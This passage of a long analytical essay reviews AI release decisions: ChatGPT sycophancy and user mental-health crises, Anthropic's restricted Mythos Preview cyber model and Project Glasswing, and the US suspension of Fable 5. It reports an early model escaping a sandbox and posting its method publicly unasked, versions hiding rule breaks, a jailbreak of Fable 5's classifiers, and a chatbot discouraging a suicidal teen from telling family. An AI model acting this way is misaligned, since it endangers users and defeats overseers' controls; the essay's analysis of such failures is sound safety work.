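The offline tests are also imprecise. On simulated self-harm conversations, OpenAI scored GPT-5.2 Instant at 0.920 in March 2026 and 0.976 in May. That gap is larger than many of the differences between models that the tests are supposed to detect, so canceling a launch over every small decline would be unreasonable.

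### Dependence and crises among users

People noticed HH's flattery in two days, but emotional dependence builds up slowly. In March 2025, before HH, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them in a way nobody ever had. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not searching conversations for psychological distress.

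Hill and Valentino-DeVries report nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. One man in Toronto came to believe he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet, and ChatGPT advised him to warn national security agencies. Cases that reporters collect can't establish how common such crises are, or how many would have happened anyway, but they can help testers decide what to look for.

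One of those who died was Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had signed up for ChatGPT for help with schoolwork. He began talking to it about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and eventually gave him instructions. These conversations began before HH existed, so even a perfect test of HH would not have prevented them.

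OpenAI had seen signs of this danger in 2020, when its staff studied Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to let people create chatbot friends. Some users said they needed their companions to manage depression or suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the underlying model with questions about eating disorders and suicide, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger later said that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

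Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, is a second example. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, alleging that her 14-year-old son had become dependent on one of its chatbots over about ten months before killing himself. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in November 2025, about three years after it opened to the public. Someone could have asked before its release, even without a long trial, whether teenagers should use a product that encourages emotional attachment.

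### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and by late November the company faced five wrongful-death suits. On 6 November, two legal groups filed seven suits for six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide, according to 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese website that records corporate incidents. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing them.

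More lawsuits followed in 2026. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. In October, Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, announced another three suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

In another case from that month, Bowen Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT helped their daughter gradually stop taking an epilepsy drug, from 400 milligrams a day to none, and that this contributed to her death. No court has tested the claim, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*. If the claim is true, a reviewer who read only one day's messages might have seen only a question about a slightly lower dose.

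### How many users show signs of trouble

OpenAI published its first estimates in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. The numbers of people below are based on the 800 million weekly users reported at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
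| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, any suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added together. They are also sensitive to small errors. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, those users would make up about 400,000 of the 560,000 people in the first row. The system could also miss people, since it can't flag what they don't type. Mental health professionals told the New York Times that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking.

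More importantly, the estimates do not measure ChatGPT's effect on its users. Among 800 million people, many would be suicidal or manic in any given week even if chatbots did not exist. To measure a chatbot's effect, researchers need to know how the same people, or similar ones, would have fared without it.

### Testing replies and following people

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology came closest to measuring this. They surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and recruited 981 people to use it daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, while the humanlike voice mode, which had prompted the study, made no difference. The results don't show whether heavy use made people lonelier or lonely people used ChatGPT more. A month may also be too short, since some of the crises took longer to develop.

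Most other studies test a model's replies instead of following its users. For the October 2025 update to GPT-5, psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 replies to users in serious distress and found 39–52% fewer undesirable replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o. They agreed with each other 71–77% of the time, so even experts often differ on what a good reply is.

In August 2025, three months after the sycophancy episode, OpenAI again released a model, GPT-5, with serious faults that none of its tests measured. It later wrote tests for delusions, mania and emotional reliance and ran them on that version. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, in these deliberately difficult conversations, the August version gave acceptable replies 27% of the time for mental health and 51% for emotional reliance. The October version scored 93% and 98%.

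OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* listed long conversations among the places where the company's safeguards fell short. Since GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI's tests have included simulated users who keep talking and react to what the model writes. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI added short notes that carry warning signs from one chat to the next, and that safe replies in difficult suicide and self-harm cases spread over several chats improved by 39%. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers conversations in which no single message reveals the danger, as well as emotional reliance among under-18s.

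Tests with simulated users can find a model that ignores a warning it received an hour earlier, without putting anyone at risk. But they can't show how a model affects a real person's relationships. A model could give acceptable replies throughout and still take up so much of someone's evenings that they stop seeing other people.

### Would a longer preview have helped?

HH was sycophantic so often that a small trial that counted sycophantic replies would probably have been enough to reveal the fault. A week of use by outspoken volunteers who could compare notes might also have been enough, so HH did not need a longer preview. Harmful replies to suicidal users are much rarer, and finding them takes more users or deliberate testing. Keeping the same thousand people in a preview for a year would be a poor way to find them.

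Testing for dependence takes time and a comparison group. OpenAI could give a new model to a random group of consenting adults, leave a similar group on the old one, and ask both about sleep, loneliness and time with friends after three and six months. With 981 people in two equal groups, such a study would have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about 0.18 standard deviations, which is fairly small. Rare outcomes would require many more people. By the same calculation as for harmful replies, detecting a 50% rise in the share of users who show heightened attachment, from 0.15%, would take about 52,000 people in each group. That is large for an academic study but a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users.

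Such a study would delay each model by months, or force OpenAI to release the model more widely while the study was still running. The company also has incentives not to run one. GPT-5 was less flattering than GPT-4o, and some users found it cold. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, declared a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. HH had won its trial partly because people came back to it every day.

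Keeping the first group small matters more for harms that appear slowly, because users have more time to become attached to the model and then resist losing it. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored the model after some paying users asked for more time to move their work to another one (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI had withdrawn HH in about a day, but it did not retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until 13 February 2026, more than nine months later.

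## Claude Mythos Preview and early access for cyber defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into software that the company decided not to offer it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

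In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi calls Mythos Preview the first model since GPT-2 that its developer initially withheld from public use altogether. The danger from Mythos Preview was specific, unlike OpenAI's general worry about fake text in 2019. The remedy was also specific. People had to find software flaws, repair them and get the repairs onto users' computers, so it is possible to count how much of that work they finished.

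### What testing showed about hacking

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use. An exploit is code or input that uses the flaw, for example to crash a computer or take control of it. Many people and programs can find flaws they can't exploit.

According to Anthropic's system card, staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February. Within weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement, gives three examples. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let anyone crash a machine remotely. Another flaw was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In Linux, the model combined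 several flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of a machine.

Anthropic worried more about the model's ability to write exploits. Its researchers took 50 kinds of crash that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in the Firefox browser, and gave Mythos Preview five attempts to turn each into a working attack. It succeeded 181 times. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, according to figures quoted in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026). The gap is narrower than 181 to 2 suggests, because nearly all the successes used the same two bugs. The researchers had also removed one of the browser's main defences, which confines each website to its own process.

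The British government's AI Security Institute independently tested the model and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It also attacked a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over completely, which would take a person about 20 hours. It was the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

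With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access to them, but said it couldn't tell whether well-defended ones were at risk. Another outside test, reported in Anthropic's system card, supports that caution. The model found no new way out of a properly configured, fully patched sandbox, which is a sealed-off computer environment.

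Some faults appeared only after staff started using the model. During one exercise, a researcher's simulated user asked an early version to escape a sandbox and send a message. It did both, then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. In a few other cases, early versions broke a rule and tried to hide it. Anthropic admits that it didn't know how risky these versions were when it first let staff use them, because its automated tests were bad at imitating long sessions on networked computers. Anthropic saw nothing as severe from the final version. OpenAI learned much the same from its own staff that summer.

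### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic reasoned that the model would help attackers as much as defenders, and that it had no safeguards strong enough to stop the attackers. The company was not obliged to restrict the model. The system card says explicitly that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, did not require it to do so. Another developer with the same test results could have put the model on sale.

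The delay could only be temporary. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for such dangers, expected rivals to catch up in 6 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI was already finishing a similar model for a small group of companies.

Glasswing's launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people.

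Partners got the model with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. Anthropic monitored their use for signs of misuse but did not block suspicious requests, since a defender often needs to build an exploit to prove that a flaw matters. The model still refused some requests. *Project Glasswing* (2026), an account by the web security and performance company Cloudflare, describes how inconsistent these refusals were. In one case the model declined to examine a project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment, although the code was the same. Cloudflare concluded from the preview that such refusals could not protect the public on their own.

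### From discovery to installation

Finding a flaw protects nobody until somebody repairs it. For open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, Anthropic ran the search itself and scanned more than 1,000 projects. A possible flaw then went through several steps:

| Step | What happens | Count on 22 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The model reports a possible flaw | 23,019 candidates, of which the model rated 6,202 serious |
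| Checking | A security firm reproduces the flaw and rates it again | 1,752 serious candidates assessed: 1,587 real (90.6%), 1,094 both real and serious |
| Reporting | The project's maintainers, the people who look after its code, get a private report | 530 serious flaws |
| Patching | The maintainers write, test and publish a repair | 75 serious flaws |
| Installation | Users update their copies | Unknown |

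"Serious" here means a rating of high or critical, the top two of four levels. The figures come from Anthropic's first progress report, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). Some maintainers had asked for reports without waiting for the check, so 175 of the 530 serious flaws reported were unchecked, and only the model had rated them.

Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities in 281 projects and knew of 97 patches, according to figures Openwall (2026) relayed to its open-source security mailing list.

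People who find a flaw customarily keep the details private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Anthropic follows this rule, so outsiders can't yet inspect most of its findings. Instead, it publishes a hash of each one, a short code computed from a document that changes if the document is altered even slightly. When Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the company hasn't rewritten them. A match proves that Anthropic had written down the finding by the time it published the hash, but not that the finding is correct.

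Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many reports were still within their 90 days, it was probably missing some patches that maintainers had published without an advisory, and the maintainers were overloaded. It also reported that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only flaws that had already been patched, and 455 of the 530 had not, so it will rise as maintainers patch the slower ones.

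Nobody measured the installation step, which may be the most dangerous. A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and every computer that hasn't updated still has it. ExploitBench, a test developed mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, gives models what an attacker has on the day a patch comes out: a flawed version of the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and the patch that repairs it. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview gained the highest level of control for 21 of the 41 flaws tested. No other model reached that level for any flaw with the same setup. Keeping such a model away from attackers is therefore especially valuable while users are still updating, which can continue long after the maintainers have finished their work.

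### Companies and volunteers

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, ran an early version of Mythos Preview on its own code and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single release, Firefox 150. An earlier search with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla's account of the work, says other teams may have to put everything else aside, as Mozilla's apparently did. The company is still optimistic that defenders can now find every flaw.

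Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. It says it fixed the ones that needed action, but did not say how many that was.

These companies could move quickly because they controlled almost every step. Each had its own paid staff to run the model and write the patches. Anthropic saw the same pattern among customers using a public model. In three weeks, companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code, while maintainers of open-source projects had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

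Many of those maintainers are volunteers, and reports from other people using AI were already overwhelming them. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, said he was spending hours a day on security reports before Glasswing started. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly.

That request puts Anthropic in an awkward position. On 22 May it had yet to report another 827 confirmed serious flaws. If it reports them all, maintainers may miss the important ones, but the people who could fix the flaws won't know about any it holds back. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, warned in June that other researchers, and possibly attackers, would find many of the same flaws during the wait. By September there was some evidence that other researchers were finding them. *The Anthropic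 Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

Letting the model write the patches would only solve part of the problem. When Cloudflare tried it, some patches fixed the original bug but quietly broke something else. Some security teams now aim to install a patch within two hours of learning about a flaw, but if testing takes a day, they can only do that by skipping the tests. Cloudflare recommends designing systems so that a flaw is hard to reach and does little damage, which is the kind of protection it sells. That is sensible advice for a large company, but a volunteer with a full-time job elsewhere is unlikely to redesign a twenty-year-old project.

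### The dispute over the public ledger

Anthropic lists its open-source findings in a public ledger, with totals on a dashboard. By 2 November it had reported more than three times as many flaws as it had in May, though the later totals include findings by its other models.

| All levels of severity | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
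| Patched, by Anthropic's count | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

A week later, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck published a review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He counts only 217 findings marked as fixed in the ledger, 15 more than in September, and calls the result a "staggering failure". By his count, Anthropic's findings account for 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, about 0.5% of the year's total.

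The figure of 217 is correct but poorly measures how many flaws maintainers have repaired. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the review with the dashboard and found that the 217 are the patched findings whose status in the ledger is "fixed". Anthropic (2026) counts 629 for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report. On that count, patches rose by 208 between September and November, not by 15. Anthropic's definitions don't seem to explain why the other 412 lack the "fixed" status. Garrity pointed out a similar mismatch in September, so he has good reason to complain about the bookkeeping.

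The choice of denominator matters even more. Dividing 217 by all 37,966 candidates gives 0.6%, but most candidates are unchecked guesses, and maintainers can't repair a flaw they haven't heard about. Maintainers have patched 12% of the flaws Anthropic has reported.

VulnCheck also seems to have misread the duplicates, which rose from two to well over 1,600 in two months. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a "duplicate" as two of Anthropic's own findings that turned out to be the same bug. Such duplication is sloppy, but it doesn't support Garrity's inference that other people were finding the flaws first.

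VulnCheck's claims about the quality of the findings are better supported. Anthropic says that 94.2% of the findings reviewed by security firms were real, but this figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, and the firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates. The model also overstates the severity of flaws. Among those that both it and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5% as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

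Curl had a worse experience than either percentage suggests. In the spring, only one of five supposedly confirmed findings was a real vulnerability, and its severity was low. According to VulnCheck, by November Stenberg had received 45 more reports and reviewed 34, rejecting 19, confirming six as low severity and leaving nine undecided. Even if all nine prove real, fewer than half of the 34 will have been vulnerabilities. Curl is an unusually hard target because people and programs have searched it many times, but reviewing the 19 false reports still took time.

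Anthropic has been passing more of the checking to maintainers. Of its 5,087 reports, 3,225 went out without an outside check. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, notes that the maintainers who received these had asked for everything in bulk, and that since October others can request a scan and sort through the results themselves. This is fair to the people who asked for it, but it shifts the work to them without increasing the overall capacity to handle reports. Curl, by contrast, has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public issues since 26 October, because handling them privately had become too much work.

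Cornelißen runs a small AI scanning service that checks every finding before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, or eight per project, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Anthropic averages slightly fewer reports per project, at 7.5, so the number of reports can't be the main reason for its lower fix rate. The main reason may be that Cornelißen's reports contain better evidence, though he may also have picked projects with more responsive maintainers. Both he and VulnCheck have services to promote.

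None of these figures covers the partners' own software. When Microsoft or Cisco finds and repairs a flaw in its own code, nothing appears in the ledger. Anthropic said that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws after a month, but it gave no total for repairs. The ledger therefore covers the part of Glasswing where repairs were slowest, while the partners' repairs to their own software, which probably went best, are the hardest to check. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 large organisations published, and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. Organisations usually publish a flaw when they have a patch for it, so the increase is indirect evidence that they were repairing a lot.

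### Was Mythos Preview as exceptional as Anthropic said?

The security writer Bruce Schneier was impressed at first. In April, he called Mozilla's total "an extraordinary number" in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). By June he was calling Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He was also suspicious of data showing so many flaws and so few patches, and objected to Anthropic asking people to trust it.

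The accusation that the restricted release was a publicity move resembles one researchers made about GPT-2, and it is just as hard to settle. On the day of the announcement, Willison noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity, but he thought the caution was justified. This was partly because the maintainers of Linux and curl had separately reported a sudden improvement in AI-written bug reports. He also looked up the OpenBSD fix and found that the surrounding code really was about 27 years old.

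Schneier's claim about finding flaws is easier to examine. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June and treated finding and exploiting flaws separately. It combined about fifteen tests of exploitation and put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. It could not tell how large the advance was in finding flaws. Partners found far more flaws after they got the model, but they were also spending far more on the search, with up to $100 million in free use. Nobody has published a comparison that gives an older model the same budget and code.

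When Cloudflare, one of the partners, ran other leading models with the same tools, the models found "a fair number of the same underlying bugs". They described bugs well but stopped there, whereas Mythos Preview combined several minor bugs into one serious attack and ran it to prove that it worked. Mozilla, another partner, says it saw no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. The rise in its fixes from 22 to 271 suggests a better model, but the team also had more practice by then and may have searched more of the code.

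Some of the confusion arose because Mythos Preview had two versions. Critics said that OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI, that was roughly true of an early version, but the version that Glasswing partners received in April was much stronger.

Schneier may be right about finding flaws, though he cited no test results, and Anthropic seems to be right about exploits. Exploits matter more to the decision to withhold the model, because attackers need working exploits and Mythos Preview stood out at producing them. Defenders mainly need to find flaws, and they can do much of that with public models. The evidence therefore supports withholding the model from the public better than it supports the claim that defenders needed it.

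### What the head start achieved

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for the general public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). That was 63 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, so a maintainer who received a report on 7 April would still have had 27 of the customary 90 days left. Most maintainers received theirs later.

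The timing is surprising, because a week earlier Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for such a release. It had also explained that safeguards are hard to make both strong and precise, since a defender and an attacker can make the same request. With Fable 5, Anthropic largely gave up on precision. When a user asks about cybersecurity or biology, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Selected partners got Mythos 5, the same model without some of the safeguards.

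If that barrier held, defenders kept their head start after the release of Fable 5, because the public got the model without its hacking ability. Against users who got past the barrier, defenders would have had only the two months of restricted access to prepare. By 22 May, two thirds of the way through that period, maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws reported to them.

Competitors' releases also limited the defenders' head start. GPT-5.5 was generally available by 18 May, within six weeks of the announcement of Mythos Preview. If Mozilla used roughly the same early version of Mythos Preview that Epoch AI compared with GPT-5.5, the public could by then use a model about as capable as the one that found the 271 flaws in Firefox, though with safeguards against misuse. Mythos Preview's lead in building exploits lasted longer. Epoch AI estimates that a model that only kept to the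 trend would match it around November 2026, with a range of July 2026 to May 2027.

Within those limits, the head start clearly helped organisations that could repair their own software. Firefox's users got 271 fixes before any public model could build exploits as reliably as Mythos Preview. Some of those fixes would have happened anyway with public models, but probably later. Other partners probably made thousands more fixes. Open-source projects gained less, although companies, governments and Glasswing's own partners all depend on their code.

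It is harder to say whether the delay prevented attacks. AI-assisted attacks rose in the autumn, but of Anthropic's 442 catalogued flaws, VulnCheck knew of only two that had been exploited. Garrity takes this as a sign that the flaws were never very dangerous, but the count would also be low if maintainers had fixed the flaws before attackers noticed them.

Anthropic's funding went mainly to finding flaws, which was already becoming the easy part of the work. At the launch, it donated $4 million and offered $100 million in free use. In June it said it would gradually shift its support towards reporting and repairing flaws and installing the fixes. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes Anthropic's next large contribution, a fund for open-source security made up of $35 million in credits for using Claude. The credits can help maintainers write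 patches, but don't pay them for the time they spend reviewing those patches.

A longer delay would not have solved this. Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic's totals grew by about 21 reported flaws and three patches a day. At that patching rate, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the 4,458 flaws still open in November, even if Anthropic reported no more. Many of those reports will turn out to be false or trivial, but even if only a quarter need a patch, the work would take about 11 months, longer than the seven-month lead that Epoch AI estimated.

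## United States government review of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary process for AI developers to show their most powerful models to the US government before release. Ten days later, the government restricted Fable 5 so severely that Anthropic took it offline, three days after releasing it. At the end of June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to about 20 organisations at the government's request. Neither restriction followed the order's process, because federal agencies were still designing it.

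### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Section 3 of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the agencies 60 days to set up a review with these steps:

| Step | What the order provides | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | A classified test of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" | A group of agencies, including the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA) |
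| Designation | A model above a set threshold becomes a "covered frontier model" | The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials |
| Government access | Up to 30 days with the model before "other trusted partners" get it | The developer, who can decline |
| Partner access | Early use by selected organisations, to protect critical infrastructure | The developer and the government together |
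| Public release | No authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit | The developer |

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to other trusted partners, which would normally precede public release. News reports often describe them instead as the period before public release. A developer that followed every step would give its model first to the government, then to chosen organisations and then to the public. The order does not set a length for the second stage.

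The test covers only hacking, so a model with GPT-4o's faults could fall well below the threshold. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know beforehand whether a model will exceed it, and that the public has no chance to comment on the criteria. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a developer that knew the test could train a model to score just under the threshold.

The order also leaves open what happens if the agencies find a serious problem or run out of time. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, concluded in *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that a developer could apparently release the model anyway, but might fear legal and financial retaliation.

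The order also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate how software flaws are found and patches distributed. Project Glasswing had shown the need for one, because Anthropic's model found flaws much faster than maintainers could fix them.

### Why Trump did not sign the May draft

Trump had planned to sign the order on 21 May but postponed the ceremony. According to Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026), he told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and worried that it could reduce America's lead over China.

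The draft text in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* is nearly identical to the final order. The main difference is that the draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model instead of 30. It already contained the clause on mandatory licensing, but David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, still reportedly warned Trump that a voluntary review might become compulsory. PPC Land (2026) summarises reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also opposed parts of the draft, while OpenAI supported it. The Brennan Center writes that Sacks dropped his opposition once the period was cut to 30 days.

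The shorter period matters if the aim is to give defenders a head start. Epoch AI had estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. A 90-day review would use up about 42% of that lead before any private partner got the model, compared with 14% for a 30-day review. The government could protect its own systems during the review, but hospitals and banks would still be waiting for access.

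### How the government suspended Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Before the release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total red-teaming the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic said at the launch that it expected people to find narrower jailbreaks.

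Fable 5 relied partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set them to block many harmless requests as well. With this "safety margin", someone who got slightly past the classifiers would usually reach only harmless material.

On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive that the Commerce Department had issued under its export control powers. The directive barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards that only selected partners had. The ban applied to foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

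The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main backers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw.

### The dispute over the jailbreak

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic said the technique had exposed nothing unique to Mythos-class models. When it tested weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, many could find the same flaws. Every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

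If those results are right, suspending Fable 5 did little to stop an attacker, who could have used another model still on sale. But the results come from Anthropic, whose product the government had suspended, and the company's first account was incomplete. On 12 June it described the flaws as minor and previously known but did not mention the exploit code.

Other people's judgements mostly support Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models didn't also pose. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards used before and after the suspension and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department,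 so the department's specialists seem to have thought well of the safeguards on the model it suspended.

One official also told Fox Business that Anthropic had not taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough, even though several sources said the company knew Fable 5 would be the first test case for the new order. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call included no details, only a request to take the model down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic offered to fix the problem but wanted to keep the model online in the meantime.

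Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to the standard behind it. The company argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new frontier model. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it does so under a law with a transparent and fair process.

More red-teaming would probably not have prevented the dispute. The testers had looked for universal jailbreaks and found none, and Anthropic had predicted narrow ones. But they had not agreed before the release on which kind of jailbreak would justify withdrawing the model.

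### What changed before Fable 5 returned

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, which numbered more than 100 according to Bove. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The version with fewer safeguards came back first. Its users were known organisations that defend computer networks, whereas anyone could use Fable 5, so Fable 5's users were much more likely to include an attacker.

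Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. If attempts were independent and exactly 1% got through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The real risk is probably much smaller, because repeated attempts are easier for Anthropic to notice, and the company says whatever gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

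The new classifier also diverts a larger number of harmless programming requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users soon complained about restricted coding tasks and refusals of basic biology questions. These drawbacks were noticeable, even though the jailbreak that the classifier addressed apparently gave attackers nothing new.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the terms in a letter. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

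Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that are a significant advance in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It offered computing power, and staff to help the government's testers. Although Anthropic had objected to the suspension, it in effect agreed to more review than the order calls for, since the order covers only hacking.

To avoid another argument about what counts as serious, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It proposed four questions:

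- How far does the jailbreak take a user beyond what existing tools can do?
- How many kinds of attack does it work for?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can someone find or obtain it?

Amazon's technique would score low on the first question because weaker models could do the same things. Comparing a single jailbreak with what weaker models can do is sensible, but the standard loosens as public models improve. OpenAI's reasoning about the full GPT-2 had the same weakness.

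### GPT-5.6's limited preview

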